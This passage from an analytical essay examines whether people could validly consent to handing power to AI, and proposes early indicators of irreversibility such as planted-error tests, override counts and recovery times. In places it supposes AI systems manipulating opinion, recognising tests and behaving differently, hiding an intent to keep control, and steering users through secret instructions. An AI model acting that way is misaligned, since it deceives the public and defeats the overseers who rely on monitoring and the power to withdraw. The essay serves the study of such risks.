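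AI systems could also easily keep people from objecting to a handover without persuading anyone that it is good. If the systems select most of the news that people read and rarely select anything about the alternatives, few people will think of objecting.

### Approval after the fact

People might also approve of a handover afterward without having chosen it. A patient who thanks a surgeon for operating while she was unconscious gives up any complaint she might have had, but she still didn't choose the operation. In law, a company can ratify a contract that an employee signed without permission, but generally only if it knows the important facts and could still refuse.

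Governments have often asked for approval under much worse conditions. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the president of France, seized full power in December 1851 and held a referendum on it less than three weeks later. By then the army had put down the resistance, the police had arrested many of his opponents, and he controlled the press. About 7.4 million people voted yes and 0.6 million no. Many voters may have supported him sincerely, but we can't tell how many from the count.

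AI systems could make approval equally uninformative without arresting anyone. Suppose people look back on a handover that was equally likely to be good or bad for them. If they approve of good handovers 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent of the time, their approval raises the probability that this one was good from 50 to 75 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). Now suppose the systems become so persuasive that people sincerely approve of bad handovers 85 percent of the time. Their approval then raises the probability only to about 51 percent, because it no longer depends much on what happened to them.

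Some influence is compatible with valid consent. Parents, schools and newspapers shape everybody's opinions, and if that were enough to invalidate consent, nobody could consent to anything. An AI system that changes people's minds by showing them accurate hospital records has given them a reason to approve. But their approval loses its value if the system would have persuaded them whatever the records contained. One test is whether people who get their information elsewhere reach the same conclusion, though this works only while there are enough such people left.

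Consent is more than evidence about whether something is good, because people may also be entitled to make a bad choice. But that doesn't make approval after the fact any more reliable if people can no longer undo the handover, because approving of it is then not a choice.

### Hypothetical consent

A defender of a handover could argue that people would have agreed to it if asked. Doctors rely on this idea when they treat an unconscious patient. It seems less suitable for a society that could hold a vote.

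The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose someone owns a painting and doesn't know on Monday that it is valuable. He would have sold it for $100 that day if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. His willingness to sell on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to buy the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

Defenders could answer that they mean the consent of people who know all the relevant facts. This avoids the trouble with the painting, but then the facts justify the handover, not the consent. Saying that well-informed people would agree to a handover is close to saying that there are good reasons for it. There may be, but people can have good reasons to do something and still not have done it voluntarily.

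Kahn's railway test also relies on a hypothetical choice, namely what people would have pledged. Anyone who uses it to show that travelers didn't want the line to close can hardly dismiss similar evidence that people would have welcomed a handover. What people would have chosen can be good evidence of what they want, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act for them, just as Kahn's test wouldn't have entitled the railway to take $25 from every resident.

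If AI systems have shaped people's opinions, hypothetical consent has the advantage that we can ask what people would have said before that influence, and later persuasion can't change the answer. But someone has to estimate that answer, and a government might well give the job to an AI system because it is good at predicting how people vote. The estimate would be hard to check because the people it describes would have changed. A survey taken before the influence would be a better guide, especially if it asked about the whole handover as well as particular uses of AI.

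### Moments without consent

A single vote on a handover would be the clearest evidence of whether people consented to it, because others could later check what the question was, who was allowed to vote, what the voters knew and what would have happened if they had refused. A gradual handover leaves only purchases, contracts, votes on separate steps and silence, none of which shows whether people accepted the handover as a whole.

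But a vote on a particular day can be poor evidence of consent too. The Reichstag deputies voted on the Enabling Act with stormtroopers in the hall. A referendum on a handover to AI could have a clear question and an honest count and still be weak evidence if the voters had learned everything they knew about the handover from the systems that stood to gain power.

People can also come to accept a transfer of power that never had a decisive moment. A British monarch last refused to approve a law in 1708. No later vote abolished the power to refuse, but monarchs stopped using it. It would be hard to argue that the British lost the royal veto against their will, because for generations they have been free to campaign for its return and few have wanted to. Their acceptance is credible because Parliament could still restore the veto if enough voters asked for it.

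## Pressure, authority and the power to withdraw

Even an honest vote by well-informed people might not make a handover to AI voluntary. The voters might have agreed only because a rival country would otherwise have overrun them. They might have decided for billions of people who had no vote. And philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether people can validly give up the power to change their minds.

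### No acceptable alternative

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because no other option is acceptable. In her example, Daphne lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave, but she stays because she wouldn't survive the journey, so her choice isn't voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence and can't get out, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants there and no wish to leave.

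Olsaretti prefers to judge whether an option is acceptable by an objective standard, such as whether it meets a person's basic needs, rather than by the chooser's tastes. Someone who takes a dull job because the other offer pays slightly less still chooses voluntarily.

Suppose an accounting firm takes in $100 million a year and spends $95 million, mostly on staff. A rival hands its work to AI and cuts its prices by 20 percent. If the firm matches those prices with human accountants, it takes in $80 million from the same customers and loses $15 million a year. To avoid bankruptcy, it hands its work to AI too. The rival was making a normal profit before it switched and could have carried on as before. A handover could therefore become less voluntary as it spreads, because each firm that delegates makes refusing more expensive for the others.

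But people can survive the bankruptcy of their firm. If the owners have savings and the managers can find other work, they could refuse AI and still meet all their basic needs, so their decision to adopt it would be voluntary by Olsaretti's standard. States have a stronger excuse, because a government that kept AI out of its armed forces might lose a war, which its citizens could hardly call acceptable.

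The excuse also depends on the government's motive. A country is in Daphne's position if it races because it would otherwise be at China's mercy, but not if it races because it hopes to come out on top. In September 2026, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He added that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, which fits the hope of coming out on top at least as well as the fear of being at China's mercy.

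Nozick would have called the accounting firm's decision voluntary even if it had ruined everyone involved. In his view, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if they had no right to act that way, and the rival had a right to cut its prices. Olsaretti answers with Daphne's case. Nobody has violated Daphne's rights, but it would be strange to say she stays in the city voluntarily.

### Pressure that rivals create together

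The pressure on AI companies and states comes from one another's decisions, so they could remove it by agreement, whereas Daphne can't negotiate with the desert. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compare their situation to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will settle for the hare.

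As an invented example, suppose a lab gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races, and nothing if it slows down alone. It should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. If five rivals all have to slow down and each decides independently, the lab has to think each is more than about 94 percent likely to do so. Outside evaluators could raise its confidence by reporting what the rivals are doing.

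But suppose racing alone is worth 5, because the winner could dominate everyone else. The lab would then race even if it were certain its rivals would slow down. An agreement would now need penalties as well as reports from evaluators. Trump's remark suggests that at least one government may see the race this way.

The leaders of the labs say they want to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Landemore and Tang don't expect these statements to end the race, because Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American labs cite the same fear to argue against binding rules.

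The rivals may have an acceptable alternative as a group that none of them has alone. Each could then truthfully say that it was forced, even though the group was not. The easier an agreement would be to reach, the weaker this excuse becomes. If someone gambles away the rent and the only job he can then get is a dangerous one, he doesn't take it voluntarily, but he is partly responsible for having no other choice. A government that had turned down a workable treaty would be in much the same position.

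### The silent consensus

Some people in the AI industry may see no alternative to a handover. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, lectured on this at Harvard in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly take control of companies and governing bodies. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In November, Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

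Ball detests this consensus and thinks its supporters expect AI to displace people sooner than it will. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a reason to doubt their timing, although Ball is guessing what they would have predicted. He concedes that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

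Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike has denied and disavowed the consensus. Another researcher, Boaz Barak, thinks people should keep control and use AI to monitor other AI systems, but he expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. Amodei has also denied wanting a handover. Ball claims that people expect a handover without wanting one, which comes close to describing Barak. Statements like these don't contradict Ball's claim if they concern only what people want.

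Others do want a handover. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the industry properly, so we don't know how many people hold either view. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the supposed inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, along with the idea that only they can keep everyone safe.

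A false claim that the handover is inevitable undermines consent to it. Suppose a doctor wrongly tells a patient that she will lose her leg whatever she does, and she agrees to an amputation. Her consent counts for little because she believed she had no choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn argued in 2008 that voluntariness depends on what choosers believe about their alternatives, not on which alternatives they have. On this view, a minister who signs a handover only because she thinks it will happen anyway doesn't sign voluntarily, even if she could have stopped it.

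If the handover is inevitable, people can still welcome it, as Wendy welcomes life in her city. But their approval doesn't authorize anything, since the handover would go ahead without it.

The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt, a lab will race if it thinks its rival is only 50 percent likely to slow down. If both labs think this, both will race and feel that they were right. In Jedlička's "social singularity", by contrast, people who expect a takeover rise up and prevent it. Which outcome occurs depends partly on whether those who expect a handover think they can do anything about it.

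To find out whether people consent to a handover or have merely given up, we can ask whether they would still choose it if they could stop it. Some AI developers have answered indirectly. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo told a reporter that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

### Who could consent for humanity

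A tenant has no authority to sell the house, however freely he signs the contract. Teslo raises the same kind of problem in complaining that most of humanity hasn't consented. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

Humanity may not currently be able to consent at all. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organized to form beliefs and goals and act on them. Companies, courts and states can meet this condition. Humanity has no procedure for reaching a common decision, so it cannot agree to a handover as a group.

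People could set up such a procedure, but its design might determine the answer. Suppose a world assembly has three delegates, who all think people should hand over power only if the AI is reliable and people could take the power back.

| | Is the AI reliable? | Could people take power back? | Hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delegate | yes | yes | yes |
| Second delegate | yes | no | no |
| Third delegate | no | yes | no |
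| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the delegates vote directly on the handover, they reject it 2–1. If they vote on the two conditions and then draw the conclusion, they approve it, even though their opinions are the same. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can guarantee a consistent result for every combination of opinions on connected questions like these. The members therefore have to agree on the procedure first, and those who can predict its result may not agree to it.

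AI companies are organized well enough to make decisions, but their shareholders have given managers authority only over the company. A company can decide to sell a system that writes budgets, but it has no authority to decide that a country should use that system to write its budget.

Governments have a better claim to speak for their citizens, but John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that even a legislature may not pass its power on to others, because the people give it power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators." By this standard, Germany's Enabling Act would have been invalid even without stormtroopers in the hall. A referendum would avoid this problem because the power would come directly from the people. But a handover would affect the whole world, and even a unanimous American vote would represent only about 4 percent of its people.

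Nobody has held such a referendum, but polls give some idea of how Americans feel about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the answer in between. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll in which half of voters thought it was moving too fast.

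Someone could want AI to slow down and still welcome an AI government in fifty years. A survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research is more relevant, because it asked about the futures that AI developers hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Americans don't find these futures desirable. This is good evidence that Americans haven't agreed to a handover, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the world, and it doesn't show how Americans would vote after a long public debate.

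Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. If a lottery chose 1,000 people from the whole world, about 40 would be American, and India and China would each have 170 or more. The members' conclusions could show what people think once they have heard the arguments, but nobody outside the assembly would have given them permission to decide. A jury's verdict counts because the law makes it binding, and some existing authority would have to do the same for the assembly's decisions. Landemore and Tang want the assembly to set the pace of AI development, which people could later change more easily than they could reverse a handover.

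No assembly can include people not yet born, so earlier generations always make decisions for later ones, for instance by taking on debts or writing constitutions. Thomas Jefferson thought one generation had no right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that frequent expiry would cause constant uncertainty, and that some debts, such as the cost of a war of independence, mainly benefit later generations.

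Madison's point might also justify a handover that did later generations a lot of good. But Americans born under his constitution have been able to change it, and it has been amended 27 times. People born after an irreversible handover would have no comparable way to correct their ancestors' decision.

### Giving up the power to change one's mind

Thomas Hobbes defended an irrevocable transfer of power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined people living without a government, in constant fear of one another. To escape, they agree among themselves to authorize one ruler or assembly to act for all of them. The ruler isn't a party to the agreement, so he can't break it. A subject who withdrew would wrong everyone else who joined.

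Hobbes also denied that fear makes a choice invalid. In his view, a captive who promises a robber money for his release owes the money unless the law cancels the debt. So if the world's governments handed power to an AI system because they feared each other, he could have regarded the transfer as binding. But he allowed subjects to resist someone who tries to kill them, and he thought their duty to obey ended when the ruler could no longer protect them.

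Locke thought this was a bad bargain. He compared it to guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be devoured by lions. In his view, people entrust power to a government only for certain purposes, as someone might entrust money to a guardian for a child's education. If the government betrays the trust, the power returns to the people. The people also judge whether it has done so, since a trustee can't judge its own conduct.

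Locke expected people to tolerate many mistakes and to revolt only after "a long train of abuses" revealed a plan against them. A gradual handover might not produce such abuses, because services could keep improving while people lost influence. The revolt Locke described also required people to be able to fight. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, warns that AI could end rulers' dependence on soldiers and taxpayers, which would take away much of that ability.

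A legal right to withdraw would be no use past the point of no return. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), Arthur Sidney argues that having a human present does not amount to human control. He says a responsible person or institution must receive the relevant information and have both the authority and the technical means to intervene, and must keep all three as systems and suppliers change. A treaty that let people end a handover "at any time" would therefore have to specify who could take over the power stations immediately.

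John Stuart Mill asked a related question about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the state should let adults do as they like if they harm nobody else, but that it shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom. Mill argued that this respect can't require letting someone be "free not to be free," because the sale gives up all later use of his freedom in one act.

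This argument may rule out too much, because people are allowed to make other choices they can never take back. A kidney donor can't get the kidney back, and some countries let dying patients choose to die, which ends all their later choices. Nozick thought a free society would even let people sell themselves into slavery. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended Mill's conclusion on a different ground. He argued that courts could never be sure enough that someone had sold himself voluntarily, and that a mistake would be terrible.

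Feinberg argues that people may make irreversible choices if there is very good evidence that the choices are voluntary. A dying patient can provide such evidence by repeating a request to die over several weeks to doctors who have no stake in the decision. A society voting on a handover might find nobody that independent to assess its choice if AI systems wrote its news and advised its officials.

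Nozick's example also differs from a permanent handover in a way that even he would have to accept. The slave gives away only his own freedom. If 99 percent of people voted for a permanent handover, they would also give away the freedom of the other 1 percent and of everyone's grandchildren.

### Government as a service

Scott Alexander disagrees that all this makes handover unacceptable. In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), he treats the state as a service that people may automate if that serves them better. Few people mind who runs the waterworks as long as the water is clean, and on this view they needn't mind who runs the tax office either. Alexander describes several forms of handover and, according to Teslo, seems to favor the one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it shares their values completely, and ask it to "please arrange the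 world as you see fit".

Present governments also fail most tests of consent. Nobody alive voted for the US constitution, and a single vote almost never decides a national election. Wars and bad policies kill many people who never agreed to them. If an AI government could prevent most of these deaths, anyone who rejected it for lack of proper consent would have to justify that choice to the victims.

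The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a similar view of authority, which he called the service conception, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, an authority is legitimate over people if they do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgment. Consent plays only a small part. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. His view could therefore justify letting an AI system set drug doses, or perhaps interest rates, but it would not by itself justify a request to arrange the whole world.

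Consent matters less in Alexander's view than in Locke's, but someone still has to decide whether the AI is good enough. Alexander writes that we should determine this "to our own satisfaction." If "we" are the developers, everybody else has to take their word for it. Customers normally find out whether a service is good by using it, and they leave if it isn't.

The value of the power to withdraw depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose a good handover would be worth 10 to people and a bad one −100. If the chance of a good one is 90 percent, an irreversible handover is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so they should refuse it. If they could always withdraw from a bad handover after losing only 5, the average would rise to 8.5. If they detected only half of bad handovers in time to do so, it would be 3.75. With a 99 percent chance of a good handover, even the irreversible version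 is worth 8.9, and the power to withdraw adds less than 1.

These figures are invented, but they show why Alexander can do without a power to withdraw and most of his critics can't. He assumes people have already made sure of the AI's values, whereas Teslo doubts they ever could.

A supporter of handover could add that an AI system with the right values would return power whenever people asked. Pettit has argued that a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still not free, because he depends on the master's goodwill. The supporter might answer that goodwill is enough if it is certain to last. People could test whether it will last by asking for some powers back early, while they could still take them back without the system's help. They would learn a lot from a refusal but less from agreement, because a system that planned to keep control later would also have good reason to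 agree now.

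## Early indicators of irreversibility

Asking an AI system to give back some of its powers is one way to find out whether people could still reverse a handover. Most institutions won't try this in an ordinary year, so they need another sign that reversal is becoming harder. The figures AI companies already publish on how much work their systems do aren't a reliable one. Reversal can become harder without any change in these figures, for example when the last people who could do the work retire, and the figures can also rise while everything remains easy to undo.

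### What an indicator has to do

An indicator has to change while people still have time to act. The power company described earlier has until year 4.2 to decide to keep its remaining staff. At that point, 59 people can still run the grid by hand. Suppose the company counts these people once a year and publishes each count six months later. Just before a new count comes out, the latest one is 18 months old, so in year 4.2 the board might still be relying on the count of 71 from year 2.7. An alarm set at 59 could go off too late, so the board would have to set it at 71 to be safe.

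An indicator also has to measure people's ability to take work back, which can differ a lot from how much they have handed over. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it. A town might let AI run its payroll but have its clerks do one month by hand every spring. The clerks have little influence over the payroll the rest of the year, but they are unlikely to lose that influence permanently.

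Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as the end of a sequence in which authority passes to AI systems, people's influence erodes, and then the realistic ways of restoring it disappear. Figures on delegation measure the first step. They can change very early, but a society might go no further, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A warning of irreversibility therefore has to come from changes in those safeguards.

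Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior by AI systems, draw a similar distinction in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. They rated 12 scenarios for losing control of AI on severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. A gradual handover could score low on severity for years, since few people would suffer, while its persistence score kept rising.

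Finally, an indicator has to be hard to manipulate. A company that wants to avoid regulation can choose a measurement method that makes it look good, and a ministry can hold its drill in a quiet week. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Results that everyone can see, such as whether the lights stayed on while people ran the grid, are harder to fake.

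### Slow recovery from shocks

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) explains that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold, because the forces that normally push them back have weakened. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

It also happens in the earlier model of human influence, d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *p*, where *x* is influence and *p* is the pressure to delegate. Influence collapses once pressure exceeds 0.385. After a small shock, influence returns to its resting level at a rate of 3*x*² − 1, which is how steeply the right-hand side of the equation falls as *x* rises. The table counts one unit of time as a year. Its last column assumes a steady stream of small random shocks, which makes the variance of influence inversely proportional to the recovery rate.

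| Pressure *p* | Influence *x* | Recovery rate | Years until a shock has half worn off | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.357 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

At a pressure of 0.357, 93 percent of the way to the threshold, influence has fallen only from 1 to 0.70, but the recovery rate has fallen from 2 to 0.47 and the variance has grown about fourfold. Someone who watched only the level of influence would see a moderate decline and miss that recoveries take four times as long.

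In a hospital, a shock might be a day when the AI system fails. Suppose the staff need two days to clear the backlog after the first failure, then three, five and nine days after the next ones. They cope every time, but the lengthening recovery is a reason to worry.

This kind of warning works only for collapses that result from weakening feedback. The power company loses 12 percent of its staff every year, and the decline doesn't change as the last date to decide passes. A war could also push a society over a threshold while it was still far from it, before recovery had slowed much. If pressure rises quickly, there may be too few shocks along the way for anyone to measure whether recovery is slowing.

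Benjamin Todd estimates that a gradual handover might take only five to ten years, so the record would also be very short. Suppose researchers measured influence once a year for five years far from the threshold and for another five at a pressure of 0.357. The variance measured in the second period would have to be more than six times that in the first to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A real fourfold rise would pass that test only about one time in three. Detection would be even less likely if successive readings resembled each other, as they do when recovery is slow.

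False alarms are another problem. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they looked only at the runs that had collapsed, they found apparent warning signals too often. Researchers who test these signals on famous historical collapses can therefore come to trust them too much.

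An ecologist can compare many lakes, but there is only one human society, and it has never gone through a handover before. There are many hospitals and power companies to compare, and they can also create the shocks themselves. A hospital that switches off its AI system for a weekend every three months can measure its recovery time in each test, without waiting for accidents.

### The share of work that AI leads

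Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work in response to a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve it. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

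*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

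Anthropic was therefore using its own product to judge how much work that product does. It plans to bring in outside evaluators, who could have people rate a sample of the same tasks. Pistillo and colleagues point out that even an accurate average could hide heavy AI involvement in one area. If a line of research involved only 20 of the 378 categories and AI led all of them, AI could be improving itself in that area with little human involvement while the company-wide figure stayed near 26 percent.

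The growth since February is also a poor basis for a forecast, because if the share had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have passed 100 percent by about mid-November.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October success rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for those that involved writing code to serve models.

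The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If they learn what the agents are good at and give them more of it, the rate goes up even though the agents haven't improved. If they start handing over harder tasks, the rate may fall even as they delegate more. Either way, the rate doesn't measure whether the researchers could still do the work themselves.

### How fast AI is improving

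Faster AI progress can make a warning less useful, because people may still need as long as before to reverse a step. Suppose a warning would normally come two years before the point of no return, and a reversal takes 18 months. If AI development and adoption become twice as fast, the warning comes only one year ahead, which is six months too late.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capability had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent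 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if a faster race is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions.

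A company's public statements can also be more reassuring than its internal ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, the level at which the company's early-warning threshold applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the same report, in which the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

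METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may have crossed the threshold for R&D speed-up, even though Anthropic's public report the next month put the speed-up below it. Choosing a threshold in advance therefore doesn't guarantee an early warning, especially if the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold.

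In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully develops its own successors less than a year away. He emphasizes that METR found no clear bottleneck, but allows that one could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong. METR's own range is wide enough to change the date considerably.

A faster pace doesn't prove that people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. People's safeguards may still be adequate even if the gap between the two is widening, and may have been inadequate all along if it is constant.

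Companies may also go from partial to complete delegation quickly. Pistillo and colleagues explain why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps get faster. Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take people ten days, and AI needs a tenth of a day for each. Automating the first step shortens the project from 100 days to 90.1, which makes it 1.1 times as fast. Automating the last step shortens it from 10.9 days to 1, which makes it nearly 11 times as fast. The company therefore has the strongest incentive to remove people when they do only one step, which could be checking the results.

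Anthropic already seems to face this pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite its report that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

### Whether people can overrule AI and prevail

If people rarely overrule an AI system, it may be nearly always right, or they may have stopped checking. The committee in *AI 2027* had stopped objecting because the AI always persuaded its members. Its count of overruled decisions would have been close to zero, as it would be for an excellent system with alert supervisors.

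A count of past overrides is also of little use for predicting what people will do on the rare occasions that matter most. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a night in September 1983 when a Soviet computer and satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. If he had never overruled the system before, nobody could have predicted from his record that he would do so that night.

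Institutions can learn more by planting errors and counting how often people catch them. Airport screeners in the United States already see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories process samples whose results inspectors already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same for AI companies. Testers would plant flaws in AI agents' work and measure how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They would also submit flawed proposals for major decisions and count how often people reject them.

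Planting errors for reviewers to find can quickly reveal a decline in how many they catch. If reviewers normally catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a fall to 60 would be clear after one round. But the results would probably overstate reviewers' usual performance, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of this kind for its human reviewers, but both companies report how much people review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the 50 make up between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 coding sessions reached human review.

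These rates aren't alarming in themselves, because automated monitors screen most of the activity first. IT之家 reports that a separate monitor at Anthropic, which can stop agents before they act, blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August. But the monitors may share blind spots with the agents, so it matters a lot whether people would notice what the monitors missed.

After people notice a problem, they also have to succeed in stopping it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report this delay regularly, because it would grow if reviewers became overloaded. If people reviewed 50 flags a week, a sudden batch of 5,000 would take them 100 weeks, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

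Human approval can also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the share who chose it without the agent's influence. Still, it suggests that counting human approvals is a poor way to tell whether people or AI systems are making the decisions.

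### How well people perform without AI

Regular tests without AI directly measure whether people could take over again. The colonoscopy studies used such tests and found at most a moderate decline among trained doctors. Institutions should report newcomers' results separately. If experienced officials at a ministry score 90 out of 100 without AI, newcomers score 50, and one official in five is new, the average is 82, which may look acceptable. But unless the newcomers improve, the average will fall to 50 once everyone else has retired. Reporting the newcomers' score separately may therefore give the ministry a decade's warning.

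Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the thinking skills needed to supervise it. They want developers to design AI agents that help overseers think critically, and employers to adopt working practices that counteract the loss of skill. If they are right, people should catch a smaller share of planted errors as their unaided performance declines. A fall in both measures would be much better evidence of the problem than a fall in either alone.

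Another proposal is to track cognitive dependency, meaning that people trust AI output after a brief look, defer to it and find it hard to work without it. The researcher who proposed this surveyed 299 employees of British organizations that had introduced AI tools, and daily users reported these patterns most strongly. But the employees described themselves, and only once, so the survey can't show that AI caused the dependency or that anyone's abilities had declined. People who already found a task hard may have used AI more.

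The researcher therefore recommends following people over time and testing whether they can still challenge AI output and finish tasks alone. For institutions, the next step would be to track how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep over them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest similar long-term studies for armed forces, where they fear that small losses of human control will go unnoticed until people have given up their authority.

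*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used automated methods to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. The risk also increased over time.

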